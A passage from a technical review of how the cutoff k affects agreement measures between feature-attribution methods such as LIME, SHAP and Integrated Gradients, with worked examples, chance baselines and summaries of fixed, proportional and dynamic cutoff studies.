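For the film review, p is 0.67 and tau is 0.33. The first figure looks much better only because p ranges from 0 to 1, while tau ranges from −1 to 1.

### Six methods on news articles

For their text experiment, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify AG News articles by topic. They explained its predictions with six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a regression like LIME's, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. They set k to 11, which was 25% of the average text length.

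Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same rank in both explanations. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement in over 90% of the top features, but many of those words may have been in both top-11 sets at different ranks. Feature agreement was higher, at 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, one of the pairs that agreed better. These two methods shared six or seven of their 11 words, while random selection would give about three.

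Restricting the comparison to the top 11 therefore did not remove the disagreement, and it may not have removed all the noise. If only a few words in a news item matter, most of the top 11 belong to the tail. Two methods that agreed on which six words matter most and picked the other five at random would also have a feature agreement of about 0.61.

But noise at the bottom of the top 11 can't explain the low rank agreement. Two methods that always agreed on the first two words and their order would have a rank agreement of at least 2/11, or 0.18. Most pairs had less than 0.1, so they must often have disagreed about the first or second word. Rank agreement isn't always this low. When the researchers explained an image classifier by scoring segments of each photograph, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85.

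### How researchers have chosen k

The cutoff of 11 came from the length of the texts. Other researchers have used quite different values, for largely unrelated reasons.

The correct k is known when researchers control what the model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial tokens into copies of real texts and made the label depend on those tokens. The label depended on one token in the simplest version, so k was 1, and on a pair of tokens in two other versions, so k was 2. Models trained on a mixture of original and altered texts labelled at least 99.7% of the altered test texts correctly, while models trained only on the originals got 50%, no better than guessing. The models trained on the mixture must therefore have relied on the inserted tokens.

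Bastings and colleagues measured what share of the inserted tokens appeared in each method's top k, which amounts to feature agreement with a known right answer. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. If one method finds the decisive tokens and another misses them, the two disagree even at the correct k. So at least some of the disagreement between methods is real and would remain with a better choice of k.

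Outside such experiments, even simple shortcuts vary in length. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10" or "7 / 10". The first rating has four tokens and the second has three, so a cutoff of 1 or 2 would leave out part of each.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, chose k to suit a display. They showed three professional fraud analysts the top 6 of 111 features for each payment the analysts had to accept or decline. The analysts averaged 43 to 50 seconds per decision when they had an explanation, so a short list made sense. The paper also used the top six features to compare the methods. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method designed for decision trees, shared 53% of their top features, while LIME shared 41% with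 SHAP and 23.5% with TreeInterpreter. These figures measure how much the analysts' screens would have differed, but they don't show that the model relied on six features.

In *The Disagreement Problem*, Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for a dataset about criminal defendants that has seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Feature agreement on this dataset was higher than most of their other measures.

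The value of k can also come from human annotation. Kamp and colleagues used k = 4 as their main fixed cutoff for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified the label. The annotators highlighted four words on average, but the standard deviation was three, so the number varied widely between pairs. A cutoff chosen this way suits a comparison with human explanations, but it is harder to justify for a comparison between two methods, because the model may rely on more or fewer words than a person does.

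In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) studied a model that rates beer reviews in two steps. One part selects words from the review, and another predicts the rating from those words alone. They kept only reviews in which they could show that the other words made no difference. The table gives a rare comparison between the average number of selected words and the average number that human annotators highlighted in a sample of reviews.

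| Aspect of the beer | Words the model selected | Words people highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 16.9 | 23 |
| Aroma | 11.2 | 18 |
| Palate | 9.1 | 13 |

For every aspect, people highlighted more words than the model selected. The right k would also differ between aspects, even with the same reviews and model design. Some of the selected words may have been unimportant, because the model's training favored unbroken phrases.

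Camburu and colleagues also counted a word as clearly relevant if removing it changed the model's predicted rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step between two ratings in the data. Kamp and colleagues describe this threshold as a cutoff on attribution scores, but it applied to the model's output. Usually only one or two words per review met it. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is probably very strict, and that a word below it may still matter in combination with others. To illustrate the methods, they highlighted the top 10 words in each review and listed the top 5. A reader could therefore use this paper to justify setting k to 1, 5, 10 or 23.

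A threshold on the attribution scores themselves would have a different problem, because scores tend to be smaller in longer texts, as Kamp and colleagues note. SHAP scores, for example, add up to a difference between two model outputs. If that difference is 0.9, the average score is 0.09 in a ten-token review and 0.005 in a 179-token review. A threshold of 0.1 that selects several words in the short review might select none in the long one.

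### Why one value of k does not carry over

Neely and colleagues consider it difficult to set k systematically across models, tasks and datasets. The most obvious obstacle is that inputs vary in length. In e-SNLI they range from 5 to 113 tokens, so a cutoff of 4 covers 80% of the shortest and less than 4% of the longest. Krishna and colleagues' cutoff of 11 would cover more than half of an average SST sentence but only 6% of an average IMDB review.

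Tasks also differ in how many words they depend on. Bastings and colleagues contrast film reviews, where the overall sentiment determines the label, with toxic comment detection, where a single toxic phrase is enough. A cutoff of 3 might capture the whole phrase in a long comment but miss most of the evidence in a much shorter review.

The choice of k depends on the model because models split text differently. If a transformer's tokenizer breaks a rare word into three pieces, that word can take up three of the top five places, but it would take up only one in a model that uses whole words as tokens. A repeated word can also take up several places. In one beer review from Camburu and colleagues, SHAP's two highest-scored tokens are both "aroma", at different positions. A method that chose only one of them would lose a point of feature agreement, although a user reading a list of words might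 see no difference.

Kamp and colleagues object that a fixed cutoff can also fall between two nearly equal scores. In the film review at k = 3, B includes "acting" (.25) and leaves out "but" (.22). If B had scored "but" .04 higher, "but" would have replaced "acting", and feature agreement with A would have fallen from 1 to 0.67.

### How the results change with k

The next table shows how agreement between methods on the film review depends on k. C, the third method from the earlier example, ranks the tokens in the same order as A, except that "drags" falls to seventh place and "superb" to last.

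| k | Feature agreement, A and B | Rank agreement, A and B | Feature agreement, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 |
| 5 | .80 | .80 | .60 |
| 6 | .67 | .67 | .67 |
| 7 | .57 | .57 | .86 |
| 8 | .75 | .50 | .88 |
| 9 | .89 | .44 | .89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | .40 | 1.00 |

Feature agreement between A and B is perfect up to k = 4, falls to 0.57 at k = 7 and then rises again. It rises because larger sets drawn from the same ten tokens must overlap more, even though the two methods rank the unimportant tokens in exactly opposite orders. At k = 9, the two sets must share at least eight tokens, so feature agreement cannot be below 0.89. Rank agreement does not recover, and by k = 10 it is down to 0.40, while feature agreement is back at 1.

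The choice of k determines which method looks more like A. At k = 4, B agrees with A twice as well as C does, but at k = 7, C agrees with A better than B does, even though C ranks A's most important word last. Both cutoffs sound reasonable, because 4 is the average number of words that the e-SNLI annotators highlighted and 7 is within the range that the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study said they read.

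Studies that vary k on real data have found similar effects. For the seven-feature dataset, Krishna and colleagues reported that rank agreement and signed rank agreement decreased as k increased. Kamp and colleagues compared six methods on e-SNLI at different fixed cutoffs, using their agreement@k measure. SHAP and LIME agreed far better than any other pair, especially when k was small, while agreement between most other pairs rose with k. The gap between the best pair and the rest would therefore be wider in a study with a small cutoff than in one with a large cutoff.

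Some comparisons depend less on the cutoff. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 copies of a network at a time, varying either the initial weights, the order of the training data or which units dropout randomly switched off during training. They then measured how much one attribution method's top features overlapped between equally accurate copies, using the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. The overlap changed with the cutoff, but the ranking of the sources of randomness mostly did not. Copies with different initial weights generally had less overlap than copies that differed only in data order or dropout, and sources changed rank mainly when their overlap values were already close.

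Apicella and colleagues used tabular and image datasets in which every input has the same number of features, so each percentage corresponds to one fixed k per dataset. Their results suggest that a ranking of conditions can be more dependable than any single agreement figure. The reversal between B and C in the film review shows that the ranking is not always stable, so researchers have to check it by reporting results for several values of k.

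## Letting the cutoff vary with the input

Reporting results for several values of k shows how much the results depend on the cutoff, but each value still applies to every input in the dataset. Two kinds of cutoff let k vary. A proportional cutoff sets k as a share of the input's length, and a dynamic cutoff sets it for each input and method, using the scores or the model's behaviour.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, give an example of why letting the cutoff vary could help. A classifier labelled the sentence "It's just incredibly dull" as negative. An explanation limited to 20% of the tokens highlighted "incredibly". When they raised the limit to 40% and let their procedure choose both the length and the attribution method, the explanation highlighted "incredibly dull".

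A fixed cutoff can also be too large. *Learning to Explain* (2026) sets one k per dataset from the average number of words that annotators marked. This gives 3 for SST-2 (film reviews), 9 for HateXplain (hateful posts) and 15 for CoLA (grammatical and ungrammatical sentences). If a text has fewer than k tokens, the procedure selects all of them, so two methods that return only positive scores agree perfectly on that text, whatever the scores are.

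Attribution methods also differ in how widely they spread their scores. If one method gives nearly all of its score to two tokens and another spreads it over ten, a cutoff of five adds three unimportant tokens to the first explanation and cuts the second in half. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem in tracing a model's output back to its training documents. The best number of top tokens differed between tasks, and the researchers suspect that it depends on how broadly the score is distributed within a document.

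### A share of the input's length

The simplest solution is to compare the same percentage of tokens in every text. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used the top 10% of tokens in IMDb film reviews, which is about 18 tokens for a review of 179. They tested whether explanations help a student model learn to imitate a teacher model. The student saw explanations during training but not during testing. Because the percentage was the same for every explanation method, each method gave the student the same amount of information per review.

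The methods mostly selected different tokens. Integrated Gradients and layer conductance, a closely related method, shared 49% of their top tokens, and attention shared 30% with the plain gradient. LIME shared only 11% with gradient times input and with DeepLIFT, barely more than the 10% it shared with a random selection. A practical advantage of a proportional cutoff is that the overlap expected by chance is 10% for reviews of any length.

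Attention helped the student most, followed by Integrated Gradients, whether the cutoff was 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the tokens. Pruthi and colleagues also tried giving the student all the attention weights. Compared with giving it the top 10%, this improved its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points with 500 training examples, but by only 0.1 with 2,000. The cutoff therefore discarded some information that was useful mainly when the student had few examples.

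A proportional cutoff makes sense if the number of important words grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is often untrue. In the ten-token film review, the top 10% is just "superb", so the comparison leaves out "drags". A 40% cutoff would include all four top tokens, but it would select 72 tokens in a 179-token review. A proportional cutoff also gives every method the same k for a given text, so it doesn't account for differences in how methods spread their scores.

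### Attention with weights of exactly zero

Another approach is to build the selection into the model. Attention normally converts raw scores into weights with a function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Every word then gets some weight, however small. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed an alternative that can give words a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

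weight of token i = max(0, zᵢ − τ).

The threshold is the one value that makes the weights add up to 1. To find it, sort the scores from highest to lowest and take the largest k for which

1 + k × (kth highest score) > sum of the k highest scores.

The threshold is then

τ = (sum of the k highest scores − 1) / k.

For example, method A's three highest scores for the film review are .90, .40 and .30. With k = 3, the left side is 1 + 3 × .30 = 1.90 and the right side is 1.60, so the condition holds. With k = 4, both sides equal 1.80, so the condition fails, as it does for every larger k. The threshold is therefore (1.60 − 1) / 3 = .20. "Superb" gets a weight of .70, "drags" .20 and "acting" .10, and the other seven tokens get zero. Softmax would give "superb" only .19 and the full stop .08.

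For B's scores the threshold is .1925, which leaves four tokens, including "but" with a weight of about .03. The scores thus determine the number of tokens, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

The cutoff also depends on the scale of the scores. If we double all of A's scores, "superb" gets the entire weight. Since LIME and SHAP scores are on different scales, applying sparsemax to finished explanations would not give a neutral cutoff for comparing methods. Martins and Astudillo intended sparsemax for use inside a network, which can adjust the scale of its own attention scores during training.

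In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) tested whether the words selected in this way are informative. They treated an explanation as a message to a "layperson", who saw only the selected words, in no particular order, and had to guess the classifier's decision. The layperson was either a person or a simple linear model trained on such messages. The success rate was the percentage of test examples on which the guess matched the classifier's decision, even if that decision was wrong.

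The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention. For the sentence pairs in SNLI, the message contained words from the first sentence, and the layperson also saw the whole second sentence. The table uses the linear model as the layperson and compares two ways of selecting words with the same sparsemax classifiers. One takes a fixed number of words with the highest weights, and the other takes every word with a weight above zero.

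| Dataset | Fixed k | Success with fixed k (%) | Average words, automatic | Success with automatic k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5 | 85.23 | 2.6 | 85.23 |
| IMDB | 10 | 93.34 | 12.9 | 93.24 |
| AG News | 10 | 95.92 | 4.1 | 95.92 |
| Yelp | 10 | 82.50 | 23.9 | 83.55 |
| SNLI | 4 | 82.89 | 8.3 | 82.04 |

Automatic selection did about as well as a fixed cutoff, so it is useful when there is no good basis for choosing k. It was clearly better only on Yelp, where the average message had more than twice as many words. The identical results on SST and AG News are probably not independent evidence, because sparsemax gave few words there a weight above zero and the two selections may nearly always have contained the same words.

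Treviso and Martins also tried 1.5-entmax, a compromise between softmax and sparsemax that gives nonzero weight to more words than sparsemax does. With 1.5-entmax, automatic selection did worse than a fixed cutoff on four of the five datasets and better by only 0.01 points on the fifth, AG News. On Yelp, the automatic messages averaged 61 words and had a success rate of 81.38%, compared with 82.20% for ten-word messages.

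Treviso and Martins found that the layperson's success at guessing the classifier's decision first rises with k, then falls when k becomes too large. A message containing every word in the text doesn't show which words mattered to the classifier, so the layperson, which is a weaker model, can only classify the text for itself. An empty message is equally uninformative about the classifier, although on SNLI the layperson succeeded about 74% of the time with the second sentence alone. Adding a single word from the first sentence raised this by at least four points.

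For the tests with people, two annotators guessed the classifier's decisions on 200 texts from IMDB and 200 from SNLI. With sparsemax, their results differed between the datasets:

| Dataset | Selection | Average words | Human success (%) | Success of the linear model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Fixed | 5.0 | 89.00 | 89.50 |
| IMDB | Automatic | 12.8 | 87.75 | 92.50 |
| SNLI | Fixed | 4.0 | 68.25 | 88.00 |
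| SNLI | Automatic | 8.0 | 72.25 | 82.00 |

People did slightly better with the short fixed messages on IMDB and with the longer automatic ones on SNLI. With two annotators and 200 texts, the differences amount to about 5 and 16 guesses out of 400, so neither is strong evidence. But the differences for 1.5-entmax are in the same directions, at 2.75 points on IMDB and 5.25 on SNLI. The linear model shows the opposite pattern on both datasets, so the better way to choose k may depend on whether a person or a model uses the explanation.

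A high success rate doesn't prove that the selected words mattered to the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues point out that an explainer could select the first few words of a text whenever the decision is positive and the next few whenever it is negative. A trained layperson would learn this code and guess every decision correctly. Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a layperson together, and to reduce this risk they banned very common words from the messages and usually hid the decision from the explainer. On SNLI, the trained layperson still recovered 93.5% of the decisions from an average of 2.8 words, while people recovered only 58% from the same messages. Treviso and Martins themselves use communication success as a criterion of plausibility.

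However, they consider sparse attention more faithful than a selection made afterwards, because the model uses the attention weights to make its decision. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. Attention weights apply to hidden states, each of which can reflect many words, so "drags" could have a weight of zero and still affect the prediction through the hidden state at "but".

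Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words. Their measure, normalized entropy, is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same influence. For a BiLSTM, it was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax on IMDb, and 0.93 and 0.91 on SST. Sparse attention selected a few hidden states, but those states still depended on many words. Gradients and leave-one-out scores also did not identify a small set of important input words. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and these scores fell as attention became sparser.

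They also conclude that sparser attention spread importance over more of the input. This is hard to reconcile with the negative correlations they report between entropy and their sparsity parameter, since higher values of that parameter produce sparser attention. But they don't need this result for their main objection, which is that the number of nonzero attention weights is not a reliable estimate of how many input words the model used.

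Later work on transformers found a different benefit of sparse attention, which made the connections inside the network easier to trace. In a case study from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), five attention components carried 80% of the influence that one group of internal features had on an output of a sparse model. The same analysis of the ordinary model produced a much more complicated result. However, making these connections easier to trace doesn't provide a short list of important input words.

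### Choosing k by its effect on the model

To set the length of each explanation, Chrysostomou and Aletras rank the tokens with an attribution method and mask the top k tokens, for each k from 1 up to a limit. They measure how far each masking moves the model's output from its output on the full text, and use the k with the largest change as the length. This works with an existing model and any attribution method, but the model must run once for every candidate length. On long texts, testing lengths in steps of 2% made the procedure seven times faster, with similar results.

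They applied it to SST, AG News, MultiRC, which consists of reading comprehension questions, and Evidence Inference, which asks about the results of clinical trials. The procedure shortened the average explanation from the limit of 20% of the text to 16% on SST and AG News and 15% on MultiRC, and from the limit of 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference.

Chrysostomou and Aletras evaluated the explanations with two common tests of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is high if the probability of the predicted class falls sharply when the selected words are removed. Sufficiency is high if that probability stays high when the model is given only the selected words.

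They report that variable-length explanations were more comprehensive in most cases. This is true for unbroken phrases, but much less so for top-k tokens. Six attribution methods and four datasets gave 24 comparisons. Rounded to one decimal place, comprehensiveness was higher with the variable length in 9 of them and lower in 8. All six methods improved on MultiRC, while five got worse on SST. Sufficiency fell in 21 of the 24, perhaps because the explanations had fewer words.

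The gains in comprehensiveness also result partly from how the procedure chooses k. It picks the k for which removing the selected words changes the output most, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. The losses on SST are therefore surprising, since the full fixed length was one of the candidates for k.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also choose the attribution method separately for each text, again by looking for the largest change in the output. The next table gives the comprehensiveness of the top-k explanations. Where the method does not vary, the figures are for the best single method.

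| What varies between texts | SST | AG News | MultiRC | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .54 | .28 | .42 | .80 |
| Length | .52 | .27 | .46 | .82 |
| Attribution method | .57 | .41 | .59 | .84 |
| Both | .55 | .39 | .62 | .86 |

Varying the method helped more than varying the length on every dataset. On MultiRC, varying the length raised comprehensiveness by .04, while varying the method raised it by .17. If two methods rank different words at the top, a better cutoff for each can't do much to reduce the difference between them.

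A related approach looks for the smallest set of words that is enough to preserve the decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines the general problem as finding the smallest set S for which

v(S) ≥ δ.

Here v(S) can be, for example, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the words in S stay in place and the others vary. The cutoff k is then the number of words in S, which differs between inputs because some decisions depend on more words than others. The researcher chooses δ instead of k, and also has to decide how to replace the words outside S.

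Finding the smallest set can take far too long. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even in the simplest case, where fixed neutral values replace the missing features, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for all inputs. They also proved that finding a good approximation is intractable in the worst case.

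They therefore trained models to produce a small sufficient set along with each prediction. The model gives every feature a second score between 0 and 1 and selects those above a threshold. It then makes another prediction with the remaining features replaced. Training penalizes the model if the second prediction differs from the first or if the model selects too many features. In tests on images and text, this produced small, faithful sets much faster than methods that search for them after training, with similar accuracy. Like sparse attention, this approach requires a specially trained model, so it can't explain the decisions of an existing one.

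*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses the scores of an attribution method to keep enough features to preserve the prediction with a probability that the user chooses. Choosing a higher probability leads to larger explanations.

Sufficient sets are a good way to choose k for one explanation, but they can make two explanations look more different than they are. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", either word alone might be enough for a positive label. One method could select "superb" and another "brilliant". The two sets would not overlap, even though each is sufficient for the decision.

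### Peaks in the attribution profile

Kamp and colleagues proposed a dynamic cutoff that uses only the attribution profile. They look for peaks in the profile, as researchers do when detecting events in time series. A token counts as a peak if its score is higher than the scores of both neighboring tokens and higher than the profile's mean.

In the film review, the mean score is .209 for A and .208 for B. "Drags", "acting" and "superb" pass all three tests in both profiles. "But" scores just below the mean in A. In B it scores .22, which is above the mean, but it is excluded because its neighbour "drags" scores .50. Both methods therefore keep the same three tokens.

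The rule is less sensitive to near-ties than a fixed cutoff. Raising B's score for "but" by .04 was enough to change the top three tokens, yet it would leave the peaks the same, because "but" would still score well below its neighbour. The test against the mean also makes the selection depend on how concentrated the scores are. If A's score for "superb" were 3.00, the mean would rise to .419 and "superb" would be the only peak.

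The comparison with neighbouring tokens is more questionable. Kamp and colleagues use it because high scores on adjacent tokens often belong to the same signal, such as a phrase, and one token is enough to mark that signal. But the rule can never select two adjacent tokens, so it could not highlight both words of "incredibly dull". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated tokens may not match the way people group words into phrases.

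The peaks are also not necessarily the highest-scored tokens. If A had scored "but" at .35, "but" would rank third, ahead of "acting", yet the peak rule would skip it and keep "acting". The rule therefore changes both how many tokens an explanation contains and which ones, so comparing it with a fixed cutoff can't show which change made the difference.

When k differs between methods, feature agreement no longer has an obvious denominator. If one method selects three tokens and another selects those three and four more, they share either all of the first set or three sevenths of the second. Kamp and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure called agreement@k, which also works for more than two methods. The relevance of a token is the share of methods that select it:

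r(w) = (number of methods that select w) / (number of methods).

Agreement@k is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selects:

agreement@k = (sum of r(w) over all tokens) / (number of tokens with r(w) > 0).

For the sets of three and seven tokens, three tokens have a relevance of 1 and four have a relevance of 0.5. Agreement@k is therefore 5/7, or 0.71. Tokens that no method selects don't count, so methods don't score higher just because they all leave out most of a sentence. The score for a dataset is the average over its sentences.

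With two methods, agreement@k can't fall below 0.5, because a token that only one of them selects still has a relevance of 0.5. If J is the share of all selected tokens that both methods select, then

agreement@k = (1 + J) / 2.

A score of 0.6 means that the methods have in common only about a fifth of all the tokens they select, which is less agreement than readers might expect from that score. The lowest possible score depends on the number of methods (with six, it is 1/6), so scores for different numbers of methods aren't comparable.

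Kamp and colleagues tested the peak rule on e-SNLI with DistilBERT. They trained the model ten times and used the copy whose attribution profiles differed least from the others. The six attribution methods were LIME, Partition SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two that multiply the result by the input. The original Integrated Gradients method includes this multiplication, but here the name refers to the version without it.

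The peak rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens (standard deviation 1.7) for Partition SHAP and 7.3 (standard deviation 2.6) for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators highlighted an average of four. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the rule can help estimate how many words people would highlight when there are no annotations. The estimate is reasonably close for Partition SHAP, but for Integrated Gradients it is nearly twice the human average. The averages also don't show whether the rule selects more tokens in the sentences where people highlighted more.

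The effect on agreement was small. The table shows how much higher agreement@k was with the peak rule than with each fixed cutoff, for the two methods that had agreed least with the others.

| Fixed k used for comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +.10 | +.08 | +.05 | +.02 | +.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | +.01 | +.04 | +.02 | +.01 | .00 |

Above k = 5, the peak rule brought no improvement. Kamp and colleagues summed the scores across pairs of methods before calculating these differences. If the sums cover all five partners of each method, the largest gain is only .02 per pair. The largest gains were also relative to cutoffs of one to three tokens, and larger selections tend to overlap more. At k = 4, which matches the human average, the summed gains were only .02 and .01.

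Kamp and colleagues nevertheless write that the advantage of LIME, Partition SHAP and the plain gradient over the other methods disappears with a dynamic cutoff. Gains of this size could remove only a very small advantage, but the gap between the methods was large. With the same rule, model and dataset, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* that agreement@k was 0.78 between Partition SHAP and LIME but at most 0.60 between gradient times input and any other method.

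The number of peaks is also weak evidence of how many signals a method has found. If the scores were in random order, each token with two neighbours would have a one in three chance of scoring higher than both. The average e-SNLI input has 21 tokens, so random ordering alone would produce about six such tokens before the test against the mean removed any.

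## Why fixed and dynamic cutoffs give mixed results

Neely and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a systematic way of calculating k across models, tasks and datasets is hard to find and "yields mixed results". They cited Treviso and Martins as showing that a dynamic k conveys the reasons for a decision better than a fixed one, and Krishna and colleagues as finding widespread disagreement between methods whether k was fixed or dynamic.

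### Conveying a decision and agreeing with another method

Treviso and Martins measured how often a reader could recover a classifier's decision from the selected words, while Krishna and colleagues measured whether two methods select the same words. Either figure can be high while the other is low, so the two findings don't conflict.

Both papers used AG News, where the gap is easy to see. When Treviso and Martins gave their linear model ten randomly chosen words from each article, it recovered 92.4% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 97.6% for the ten words with the highest attention weights. Words that indicate the topic appear throughout a news article, so almost any ten words are enough to identify it. Yet two random selections of ten words from a 40-word article would typically share only two or three words.

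Neely and colleagues also overstate both findings. Treviso and Martins describe the success of their automatic selection as "on par with" that of a fixed k. Krishna and colleagues did not test a dynamic cutoff, since they compared the top 11 words of every article. On a dataset of loan applications they used percentages, but every application has 20 features, so the top 25% is always five. We therefore can't tell from their results whether letting k vary between inputs reduces disagreement.

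Results with different cutoffs can still be hard to reconcile because changing k also changes how much two methods would agree by chance, an effect neither paper addresses.

### Agreement expected by chance

Suppose one method selects k of a text's n tokens and another selects k tokens at random. Each token in the first set has a probability of k/n of being in the second, so the sets share k × k/n tokens on average. Dividing by k gives

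expected feature agreement = k / n.

Rank agreement has a much lower chance level. A random ranking puts any given token in the same place as the first method does with probability 1/n. Over k places this gives k/n matches on average, and dividing by k gives

expected rank agreement = 1 / n.

The articles in the experiment by Krishna and colleagues averaged about 44 words, so chance feature agreement was about 0.25 and chance rank agreement about 0.02. A rank agreement of 0.1 is therefore more than four times the chance level, while a feature agreement of 0.25 is no better than chance, even though it is the higher score.

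Chance also affects comparisons between datasets. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on the loan applications than on the seven-feature criminal defendant data, and more still on text. They suggest that disagreement may worsen with more features. Random rankings would show the same trend, because chance rank agreement falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20 and 0.02 with 44. But chance doesn't explain why rank agreement on the defendant data fell as k increased, because chance rank agreement is 1/n for n features, regardless of k. The methods must have agreed more about the first few places than about later ones.

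Using the average text length underestimates chance feature agreement when lengths vary. If half the texts have 22 words, half have 66, and k = 11, chance agreement is 0.50 for the short texts and 0.17 for the long ones, for a mean of 0.33. Using the average length of 44 words gives only 0.25.

Agreement@k has a different chance level again. If two methods each select k tokens and share r of them, the relevances add up to k over 2k − r different tokens, so

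agreement@k = k / (2k − r).

Solving for the shared fraction gives

r / k = 2 − 1 / agreement@k.

A score of 0.61 therefore means that the methods share about 36% of their tokens. If one of the methods selects at random, r is k²/n on average, so

chance agreement@k ≈ 1 / (2 − k/n).

For a 21-token sentence, the expected agreement between two random selections of k tokens would be 0.51 at k = 1, 0.55 at k = 4 and 0.66 at k = 10. This rise is similar to the one Kamp and colleagues found for most pairs of methods.

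### Word classes and phrases

In their 2024 paper on syntactic spans, Kamp and colleagues asked whether attribution methods disagree because they give high scores to different kinds of words. They used the same dataset, DistilBERT model and six methods as in their test of the peak rule. They first looked at each method's top four tokens.

Roughly 10% of the top tokens for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients times input were punctuation marks. Nearly every input consists of two sentences that both end in a full stop, so the punctuation could hardly have helped the model choose a label. Partition SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient selected kinds of words closer to those human annotators highlighted. Kamp and colleagues ran 36 significance tests comparing the first three methods with the other three and the annotators, and 25 showed a difference. Tests within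 each group showed none.

The methods with unusual preferences also agreed least with the rest. But two methods that tend to select the same kind of word can still disagree, because a sentence usually contains several words of that kind and each method may select different ones. For example, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input have similar preferences but agree poorly with each other.

Such a preference can produce disagreement within noun phrases. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", in which four of the methods had each selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them. In nearly half of those cases, gradient times input selected the determiner. A token-level comparison usually counts this as disagreement even though both methods selected words from the same phrase.

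They therefore also compared methods by syntactic span. A parser divided each input into short, non-overlapping phrases, with each punctuation mark as its own span. The average input had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 spans. A span counts as selected if any of its tokens is selected. In one sentence about shipyard workers, no two methods chose the same four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one selection. Most methods still chose a word from "are standing" and a word from "are unloading".

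With the peak rule, average agreement@k was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans, which corresponds to sharing about 36% of the tokens and 55% of the spans. Random baselines were 0.54 and 0.57, so agreement exceeded the baseline by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for spans. Kamp and colleagues concluded that methods agree more on spans.

Comparing spans does not suit every task. In a negative review, one method might select "dull" and another "film" from the phrase "a dull film". The span measure would count this as agreement, although only "dull" helps explain the decision. Kamp and colleagues themselves warn that on some tasks it can matter a great deal whether a method selects a noun or the word that modifies it.

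### Random baselines and the size of the selection

Both baselines assume that each method selects four tokens, or 16% of an average input. The peak rule selected 4.5 to 7.3 tokens, depending on the method, and larger selections overlap more by chance. If two methods select k₁ and k₂ tokens,

chance agreement@k ≈ ((k₁ + k₂) / 2) / (k₁ + k₂ − k₁k₂/n).

The effect is largest for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Their selected tokens fell in an average of 3.7 and 3.6 spans with k = 4, and in 6.9 and 6.5 with the peak rule. By the formula, this increase raises the span agreement expected by chance between the two methods from 0.57 to 0.64. The peak rule also improved span agreement most for this pair, by 0.07, so random selections of the same sizes would have produced the whole gain. On tokens, the rule raised these two methods' agreement with others by at most 0.02, while by the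 formula, chance alone would raise it by 0.02 to 0.04.

Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that methods agree more easily when they select more tokens, and they also ran a fairer test. They shuffled the scores within each attribution profile, applied the peak rule to the shuffled profile, and measured its agreement with the original. The shuffled profile contains the same scores but no information about which tokens matter. If the cutoff works well, a method should agree with other methods more than with its own shuffled scores. The table shows the results, with the lowest and highest agreement for each method.

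| Method | Tokens: own shuffled scores | Tokens: other methods | Spans: own shuffled scores | Spans: other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | .56 | .56–.78 | .64 | .64–.82 |
| LIME | .57 | .57–.78 | .65 | .65–.82 |
| Plain gradient | .56 | .58–.68 | .64 | .66–.73 |
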